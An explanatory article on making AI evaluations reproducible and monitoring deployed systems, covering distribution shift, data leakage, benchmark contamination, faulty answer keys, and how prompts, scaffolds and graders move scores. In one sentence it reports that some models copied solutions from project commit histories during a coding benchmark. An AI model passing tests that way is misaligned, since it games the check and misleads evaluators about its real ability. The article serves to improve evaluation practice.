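# Reproducible AI evaluation and the monitoring of AI systems after release

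## What makes an AI test result repeatable, and what can change after release

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does a task. Before release, developers and outside testers rely largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. After release, measurement continues as monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Both kinds of measurement apply to classical predictors, such as a program that estimates the risk of a heart attack from a dozen numbers, and to large language models, which take in text and produce text.

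A test score is useful if other people can reproduce it and if it still holds for the cases the system handles later. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a laboratory can get the same score every day for a year even if that score is a poor guide to how the system performs on patients in any real hospital.

### How a score comes about

In this invented example, a clinic wants a language model to sort patients' written messages into urgent and routine. Before release, the staff collect 1,000 past messages, and a nurse marks 100 as urgent and the other 900 as routine. The nurse's mark is the label, which means the true answer for a case. A label can also come from what later happened to the patient.

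A program called the harness then takes the messages one at a time, puts each into a prompt (the text that the model receives), sends it to the model and collects the answer. A grader decides whether the answer is right. If there are only two possible answers, the grader can be a line of code that compares the answer with the label. For longer answers, it may be a person or another language model. The harness then computes the average score. Many systems also have a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. If the clinic's system looks up the patient's record before it answers, that lookup is part of the scaffold, and the score measures the model and scaffold together.

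The invented clinic gets this result:

| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Routine messages | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All messages | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The model is right on 80 + 810 = 890 messages, so its accuracy is 89%, and it flags 17% of all messages. In use, it will receive 10,000 messages a week. If those messages are like the test messages, the staff can expect 1,700 flags a week, of which 800 will be for urgent messages, and the model will miss another 200 urgent messages.

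Choices made in several of these steps can change the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. It also found that 21.1% required answers in a specific format, which can itself be hard for a model. Under exact matching, a model gets no credit for a correct sentence if the expected answer is a single word.

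When the harness puts each item to the model more than once, evaluators also have to choose how to combine the answers. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that this choice affects what the test measures. Suppose the model receives one item five times and answers correctly twice. The mean gives 0.4 for that item, a majority vote gives 0, and pass@k, which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, gives 1. Readers cannot tell from the final percentage alone which rule was used.

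### Getting the same result again

Repeatability means that the same team, with the same set-up, gets the same result again. Reproducibility means that another team, with the original data, code and settings, gets the same result. Replicability means that a new study of the same question, with new data or new code, reaches the same conclusion. In the invented clinic, the staff check repeatability when they rerun the harness on Tuesday. A university group that receives the messages, the prompt and the model version checks reproducibility. A clinic in another town that collects its own messages and finds the model about as good has replicated the finding. (Robustness is something else: how well a system keeps its performance when conditions change. It is a property of the system, unless one speaks of the robustness of a result.)

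Calling two test results "the same" requires a tolerance for how much they may differ. The Association for Computing Machinery's *Artifact Review and Badging* includes one in its definition of repeatability, which refers to obtaining a measurement "with stated precision". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) sets a stricter standard for reproducibility, in many cases expecting agreement almost to the last bit, but treats replication as a matter of degree. Language models make the stricter standard hard to meet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that their outputs can vary even when the tester sets the randomness of word choice to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Anyone who claims to have reproduced the clinic's 89% should therefore also state how far from 89% a result could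 be and still count as a match.

Disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses, so older papers need to be read with care. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced how this happened. From 1990 at the latest, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout required his students at Stanford to leave their work so that a colleague could rebuild every figure with a single command, and he called this reproducible research. In 2006 Peng and colleagues, writing with epidemiology in mind, kept that sense and used "replication" for independent studies with new data. Then a 2009 machine learning workshop paper swapped the two words, with little justification beyond its author finding the swap reasonable, and others copied it. Political scientists and economists mostly use "replication" for both.

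ACM adopted the swapped sense in 2016 for the badges it puts on papers whose results others have checked. It changed back in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records, so the same badge name has opposite meanings before and after May 2020. ACM's definitions still do not exactly match those of the National Academies. ACM requires a replicating team to develop its own code and materials, while the National Academies require it to collect its own data. In language research, *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) set out definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible with one another. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask what the second team reused than to rely on the term.

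### A repeatable test of the wrong thing

None of these properties makes a test valid. The National Academies illustrate the difference between precision and accuracy with three arrows that land close together in the outer ring of a target. If nobody knows where the bull's-eye is, the closeness of the arrows is not evidence of good aim.

AI tests are usually meant to measure an abstract ability. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. Of the 445 benchmark papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of it. Offering some evidence is a low bar, and two reviewers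 reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, nearly half the papers gave no argument that their test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that most benchmarks are public, so others can verify the scores, and that researchers then mostly report a score as though it were the ability.

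In the clinic example, a program that marks every message as routine would be right on 900 of the 1,000 test messages. It would score 90%, one point better than the model, but miss all 100 urgent messages. Its score would be repeatable, reproducible, and probably replicable in the next town. Rerunning the test would not reveal that accuracy is the wrong metric for a clinic that cares most about urgent messages.

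Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, caution that this does not necessarily carry over to real use. To test something closer to that use, they gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to work with a language model or another source of help. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, but a better exam score would not answer the objection to using an exam as a stand-in for advising a worried person.

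### The assumption behind every test score

Suppose the clinic has chosen a sensible metric and tested the model on last year's messages. It still wants to know how the model will do on next month's. Let x be a message, y its right answer and f the model. The test cases come from a distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of message and right answer occurs. The risk of f on P is its expected loss over that distribution, which is the error rate when answers are scored as right or wrong. The clinic's test gives an estimate of 11% for this risk.

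What the clinic needs is the risk on Q, the distribution of messages in use. The usual step from one to the other is to assume that Q = P. If Q differs, the two risks may still happen to agree, but the test gives no reason to expect it, and any guarantee that rests on the test alone is a guarantee about P. (The estimate for P can itself be too good because of leakage, which is information in training or model selection that would not be available in real use.)

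For many benchmarks, it is hard even to say what P is. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they studied used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% used only readily available datasets. Their example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so good results would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

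A difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Any joint distribution splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

In the first product, a message arrives with some probability and has some chance of being urgent given its content. In the second, a patient's need is urgent or routine with some probability, and the patient writes a particular message with a probability that depends on that need. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sorts the main kinds of shift by which factors change and which stay fixed.

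Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the clinic launches a phone app, and patients begin to send short, hurried messages. The mix of messages changes, but any given message is as urgent as it would have been before. The model may do worse because it now receives more of the kind it handles badly.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flu season, when more people have flu but those who have it describe it the same way as before. Suppose the share of urgent messages in the invented clinic rises from 10% to 20%. The model still catches 80% of urgent messages and flags 10% of routine ones, so it now flags 16% + 8% = 24% of all messages. Its accuracy falls only from 89% to 88%,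 but the number of urgent messages the clinic misses each week doubles from 200 to 400.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the right answer for the same input changes. Dolin and colleagues list new medical guidelines among the causes. For example, if a new guideline requires the clinic to see every infant with a fever on the same day, the same message that was routine in March is urgent in April, and a model that learned the old rule will misclassify it.

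Dolin and colleagues use "concept drift" only where P(x) stays fixed, whereas *Shift Happens* (2021) uses "concept shift" where both conditional distributions change and either P(x) or P(y) stays fixed. In practice, the right answers and the mix of inputs may well change together, for example when a new guideline and a new phone app arrive in the same month. It therefore seems more useful to call it concept shift whenever the right answer for the same input changes, whether or not the mix of inputs changes too.

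Label shift also changes P(y | x), by Bayes' theorem. When the share of urgent messages doubles, the chance that a flagged message is urgent rises from 80 in 170 (47%) to 160 in 240 (67%). Ambiguously worded messages are now more likely to be urgent, although the definition of "urgent" is the same.

If flags rise from 17% to 24% of incoming messages, the patients may be sicker (label shift), or new patients may write in a style that the model flags more readily (covariate shift). Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the clinic cannot distinguish these two kinds of shift from the data alone. It would need labels for some recent messages or outside knowledge, such as news that flu has reached the town.

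### When the model changes and the world does not

The function f can also change even when the world does not, especially when an organisation rents a language model from a provider over the internet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and that a provider may serve it in a degraded state. The causes it lists include bugs in the software that runs the model, changes to the provider's configuration, and quantisation, which means storing the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save computation. Such changes are hard to detect from average results alone. The clinic's own staff can cause a similar change by editing the prompt.

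Rerunning the original test set of 1,000 messages helps to show whether the patients or the service has changed. If the patients have changed but the model has not, the model should still score about 89%. A change in the service may lower that score even if patients write as they did before. If the grader is a language model, it also needs checking for changes, because a change in the grader can move the score even if the answers are just as good.

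Testing before release and monitoring after it are therefore one task, because monitoring compares current performance with the earlier test results. Dolin and colleagues define the loss of performance as performance before release minus performance after, and ask whether it exceeds a margin that the users have set in advance. This calculation requires a baseline, which is the data and scores from the time of release. For the invented clinic, the baseline has to include the messages, the labels, the prompt and the model version as well as the 89% and the 17%, or the staff cannot run the same test again.

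## Check the test data for leaks and wrong answers

The invented clinic's 89% score depends on its 1,000 test messages and the nurse's labels. Leakage from the training data would make the score too high, and wrong labels could make it too high or too low.

### Eight kinds of leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the right answer, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They write for researchers who use predictive models as scientific evidence, and they distinguish eight kinds of leakage. The messages in these examples are invented, but the three medical studies are real.

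1. No separate test set: a team trains a model on 1,000 messages and reports its accuracy on the same 1,000.
2. Preprocessing on all the data: a team has few urgent messages, so it duplicates them to balance the two classes and only then splits the data. Copies of one message land in both the training set and the test set.
3. Feature selection on all the data: a team picks the words that best separate urgent from routine messages, using the test messages too, and then trains a model on those words.
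4. Duplicates: a patient sends the same message twice, and one copy goes into each set.
5. Features that stand in for the answer: a study predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of blood-pressure drugs.
6. Temporal leakage: a team trains a model on messages from June and tests it on messages from January, so the model has learned from the future.
7. Dependence between training and test cases: a study of tissue images put images of the same patient in both sets, although its claim was about new patients.
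8. Sampling bias in the test set: a study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as a leak because it has the same effect, a score that is too high. This is a loose use of the word, since no information passes from the test set to the model and the test distribution P just differs from the distribution Q that people care about. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between the training and test sets as leakage if the claim is about cases with the same dependence. For example, if the clinic's model will mostly serve patients whose earlier messages were in its training data, it may be fair to have those patients in both sets.

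### What near-copies do to the clinic's score

Suppose the supplier trained the invented clinic's model on some of the clinic's older messages, and 200 of the 1,000 test messages are near-copies of those. The model gets 198 of those 200 right, or 99%. It got 890 right in all, so it got 692 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy on new messages is therefore 86.5%, not 89%. At 10,000 messages a week, that would mean 1,350 mistakes instead of 1,100.

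The better forecast depends on where the copies came from. If patients paste in the same request for a repeat prescription every month, a fifth of next month's messages may also be near-copies, and 89% is about right. If someone exported the same inbox twice, the clinic should expect 86.5%.

### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found errors in research using machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and together they counted 294 affected papers. (The 2022 preprint gave 329, which later papers such as *scicode-lint* (2026) still cite.) They also keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which by May 2024 had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. One review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of those papers.

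These counts do not give the share of all papers that have leaks, because the two authors looked for reviews that reported problems. They call their total a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. *scicode-lint* cites a rate for one field, brain imaging, where van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the studies in a meta-analysis.

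Kapoor and Narayanan also tested how much leakage can affect a scientific claim. Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a literature search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their full code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models performed better, and only those four contained errors.

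Muchlinski and colleagues filled in (imputed) missing values for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, incorrectly reused a dataset with imputed values. Kaufman and colleagues used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The corrections remove the evidence that complex models had helped to predict wars, but they don't prove that such models never can. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers alone.

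Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets to make such errors visible. A researcher answers 21 questions, which require arguing that the training and test data are cleanly separated, that every input is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the distribution the claim is about. They report that the sheets would have revealed all four civil-war errors, though they already knew what the errors were. They also concede that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, and that a wrongly completed sheet may give reviewers false assurance.

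In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) objects that a list of eight kinds of leak does not tell a team which to fix first, and tries to rank them with experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets. Roth ran each analysis twice, once correctly and once with one deliberate leak, and compared the AUC. Fitting preprocessing steps such as scaling on all the data never raised the AUC by as much as 0.005. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Duplicates raised the AUC most for models flexible enough to memorise individual cases.

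Roth's eleven experiments on preprocessing don't show that it can be ignored. None of them isolates imputation, the step behind three of the four civil-war failures, and Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to text. But the warning about selection seems relevant to the clinic, because if the staff try ten prompts on the 1,000 test messages and report the best score, part of that score is luck.

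### When a language model has already seen the test

Contamination is a form of leakage in which a language model's training data includes the test items or their answers. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also posted. Near-copies of test items can have the same effect as exact copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, notes that contamination can also occur after pre-training (the first, longest stage of training) and that larger models are more sensitive to it.

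SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects, shows how hard leaks are to avoid. The model must repair code based on a description of a fault, and hidden tests check the repair. The original human repairs are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it.

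OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the task text, for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so for the strongest cases OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The published examples are convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI does not say how many points it added to any model's score. This method can also miss contamination, because a model may have benefited from seeing an answer even if it cannot recite it.

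Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Testers therefore also need to check which files the scaffold lets the model access.

Statistical tests for contamination look for traces of training in the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared three of them:

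- LLM Dataset Inference measures how predictable the model finds the suspect texts and compares them with similar texts that it cannot have seen. It pools many weak signals and tests whether the difference could be chance.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does without unseen texts. A second model writes imitations, and the method then tests whether the audited model's probabilities help to tell real from imitation better than the wording alone does.
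- CoDeC places another item from the same benchmark in front of each item. An example usually helps a model to predict unfamiliar text, so CoDeC reports the share of items for which it makes the prediction worse.

In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues used models with public training data and only 2,000 documents per dataset, which is closer to the size of a benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC was right in 16, but only because it classified every dataset as training data and half of them were. Across all their experiments, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). Even the best method gives false alarms if the comparison texts differ in style from the suspect ones, and auditors often have no suitable comparison texts. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that developers' openness about training data is still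 the most reliable basis for calling a benchmark clean.

### Keeping the test data secret

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, points out that a later web crawl may pick up a benchmark that was clean when someone checked it. Withholding the test data prevents this.

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on this principle, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests for models that handle both images and text: controlling quantum dots (641 trials), curating human gene variants (10,000) and recognising public-safety events (3,000). The programme launched with results from a single model (NIST, 2026), so it offers a design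 but little evidence so far. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

Withheld items can also help show whether a model's score is inflated on items its developer has seen. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for and can see part of. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model since overtaken, solved 5 of the 28 hardest-tier problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If contamination had inflated the score, we would expect the model to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. With so few problems, though, the held-back ones may have been easier.

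Secrecy has a cost, which is that outsiders cannot check the answers.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Three audits in 2026 found faults in a large share of the items in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the second audit. Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath, and published the corrections in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of the counts below were calculated from the published percentages and totals.

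| Benchmark | Auditor | Reviewed in depth | Found faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | OpenAI | 138 | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part (731 tasks) | OpenAI | 286 | 200 (AI agents with a human check) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath (350 problems) | Epoch AI | AI-assisted review, then human review | 147 (135 corrected, 12 removed) | 42% |

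The often-quoted 59.4% fault rate for SWE-bench Verified applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. Similarly, the 445 SWE-bench Pro tasks that an automated filter did not flag received no deeper review.

Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified were tests that reject correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three faults, but the description mentions only one. These tasks had already passed a 2024 review in which three experts independently checked each candidate task. Epoch AI had also called the benchmark's error rate relatively low in an earlier review, but its *SWE-bench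 Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. If a task's description leaves out something the tests require, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that reasons well. The best models pass 80.3% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. If the agent review is right that 27.4% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing some of the broken ones. They may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the tests may have been too lenient.

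Lenient tests, which pass wrong solutions, get less attention because auditors tend to start from failures. OpenAI's engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro, while the agent review found only 4.1%. Datacurve estimates that SWE-bench Pro's tests reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8.5% of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark and had a language model judge the solutions to just 30 tasks, so the figures are rough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the original projects to review repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would not accept many of the repairs.

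The invented clinic could make the same mistake. The model and the nurse disagree on 110 messages, the 20 missed urgent ones and the 90 false alarms. If a second nurse rechecks only those and finds that 10 of the first labels were wrong, the model's score rises from 89% to 90%. But if 10 of the 890 messages on which the model and the nurse agreed also have wrong labels, the model got those wrong too, and its true score is still 89%.

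### The checks in order

1. Write down which future cases the score should predict, and split the data to match. For the clinic, that may mean testing on later messages and keeping each patient in one set only. This misses links that nobody has recorded, such as two relatives writing about the same illness.
2. Search the training data for copies and near-copies of the test messages. A search for shared wording misses paraphrases and translations, and the clinic cannot search at all if the supplier keeps the training data secret.
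3. Ask of every input, including whatever the scaffold looks up, whether it would exist at the moment a message arrives. A patient's record may already mention the emergency visit that followed. This check is only as good as the reviewer's knowledge of the clinic.
4. Fit the preprocessing and choose the prompt and model on other data, and use the test set once. The clinic's records will not show earlier looks at the test set that nobody wrote down.
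5. Probe the model for memorised items, and compare its score with its score on messages written after its training ended. A model may have learned from items it cannot recite, and newer messages may be easier or harder for unrelated reasons. Testing a rented model also sends the messages to its provider, so they may not stay secret.
6. Have a second nurse relabel the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the first label. This misses mistakes that both nurses make, for instance because both follow an outdated guideline.

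## Fix and record the test procedure and the grading

Two teams can use the same model, clean messages and correct labels and still get different scores, because a score also depends on how they ask the questions and read the answers. In the invented clinic's test set, the nurse marked this message as urgent: "My chest has felt tight since this morning. Should I come in?" Before the harness can count the model's answer as right or wrong, someone has to decide which instructions go before the message, whether the prompt includes worked examples, how much text the model may write, what the scaffold may look up, how the harness finds the verdict in the answer, and what it does if it finds none.

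Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write this chain as nested functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the test data, P turns each item into a prompt, and I is inference, which runs the model m on the prompts. E extracts a verdict from each answer and scores it, and A combines the scores into one number. Berriche and colleagues used this scheme to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They could measure the effect of changing E or A exactly by rescoring stored answers, but changing P or I requires new answers from the model.

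### The prompt

Many prompts include a few solved examples to show the model what an answer should look like. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 options such as the comma and the hash sign. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". By choosing the character, the team could move any model in their ranking to first place.

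These gaps are between the best and worst separators. GPT-4o's average over all the characters was 69.3%, much nearer to its best score than to its worst, so an evaluator who picks an ordinary separator will probably not lose 45 points. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the choice of separator, though size alone did not help. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was as sensitive as the one with 8 billion. An easy remedy is to tell the model in the prompt which separator to expect, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

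Newer models have trouble with prompts too. Berriche and colleagues audited several benchmarks, including CyberMetric, whose answer template contains a placeholder where the answer should go. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, another model continued the instructions instead of answering, and two more returned mostly nothing. All four gave valid answers once the team removed the placeholder. In SecEval, the general instructions ask for the correct "answers", but some questions are worded as if only one answer were right. Models then gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of the questions that needed several, and got no credit for those questions.

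### Limits on what the model may write

Evaluators usually cap the length of an answer in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. SecEval allows five. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 through a service that requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because a few letters in the error messages happened to match the right answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

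RedSage-Bench stops the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning before it answers, so its output was cut off before it gave an answer. Its score rose by 85.9 points when the team let it finish and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer.

Sometimes a benchmark's code doesn't match its paper. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token), but its script in effect makes the model always pick the most likely token. The scores of Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, differed by 40 points between the two settings, and its answers to 274 of the 500 questions switched between right and wrong.

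Each of these three faults affected only one of the ten models, so they are not typical errors, but they are a good reason to read the raw answers before trusting a strange score. For example, reading ten of GPT-5.4's recorded answers in SecEval would have shown ten error messages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to start with small runs, read transcripts of failures, and compare early results with published ones.

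### The scaffold and its tools

If the model can use tools, the scaffold (which many researchers call a harness) determines what the model sees at each step, which tools it can call, and whether it gets another try after an error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from SWE-bench Pro, the set of programming tasks whose faults OpenAI audited. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks under a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models under SEAL. The figures come second-hand from Morph, a software vendor, and the two scaffolds differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

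The gap can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. With the SWE-Agent scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and GPT-5 Medium scored 46%. With the HAL Generalist scaffold, they scored 34% and 12%. If Claude's developer had reported only the HAL Generalist score and GPT-5's developer only the SWE-Agent score, GPT-5 Medium would have looked better, at 46% against 34%, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with both scaffolds.

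Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test, with three models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no checks. The improved one shortened the model's context to what seemed relevant, described the tools more briefly and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated loops and could return to an earlier state. Each figure is the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs:

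| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance due to scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance due to models. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and deliberately different scaffolds, so this ratio is unlikely to be universal, and they do not claim that it is. Adding one much weaker model would have lowered it.

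They also compared each pair of models under each pair of scaffolds, and the two models swapped order in six of these nine comparisons. Three of the six swaps depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts, so chance may explain some of them. The rise from the minimal to the full scaffold is better evidence of the scaffold's effect, because all three models' scores rose.

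### Memory and time

When a model writes and runs programs, its score can also depend on the computer that runs them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks at a computer's command line. Engineers kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks fixed and tried six resource settings. The strictest shut down a task the moment it exceeded its recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

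Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further reduced crashes by only 1.6 points more, but successes rose by almost 4 points because models could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large software libraries and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch. Tightening the limit therefore favours economical models over those that make good use of plentiful resources.

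On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points (227 problems, ten attempts each). Anthropic measured its own models and has not tested others rigorously. It recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Until evaluators document and match their set-ups, Anthropic would be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points.

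Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench adopted this method and gives every task eight hours, a limit that the best models rarely or never reach. With such generous limits, a score no longer reflects economy, so the cost needs reporting too. On their leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. (The software and hardware that run the model itself can also change its answers, even if every setting in this section stays fixed.)

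### How the harness reads and counts the answers

A model's score can depend almost entirely on how strictly the harness matches answers. In RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole answer had to match. The same answers scored 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Berriche and colleagues found that the choice of extraction rule affected eight of the ten models, but the median effect was 1.3 points. Most models answered in a form that all the rules could parse.

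The harness also needs a rule for scoring answers it cannot parse. One task in CTI-Bench leaves them out of the total. Gemma-4 gave only 2 parseable answers to that task's 1,000 questions, both correct, and so scored 100%. If the other 998 had counted as wrong, it would have scored 0.2%.

The same rule could mislead the invented clinic. Suppose the harness could not read the model's answer to any of the 20 urgent messages that the model missed. If the harness drops those messages, accuracy rises from 89% to 90.8% (890 of 980) and the share of urgent messages caught rises from 80% to 100%, even though those 20 patients would still be waiting.

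With multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options instead of scoring the written answer. On RedSage-Bench, switching to probabilities raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method better in general. For the clinic, scoring the written answer seems right, because the staff will act on it.

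When Berriche and colleagues applied one standard procedure to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Resampling the questions almost never changed the direction of these moves, so the choice of questions does not explain them. But the new ranks aren't necessarily correct. The standard procedure uses a language model to read and grade the answers, and its designers offer it as a way to find faults in a benchmark, not as a universally correct test.

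### Language models as graders

A language model that grades free text, such as a letter to a patient, is another source of variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs with the same set-up on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks that require outside tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks) and averaged 69.4%.

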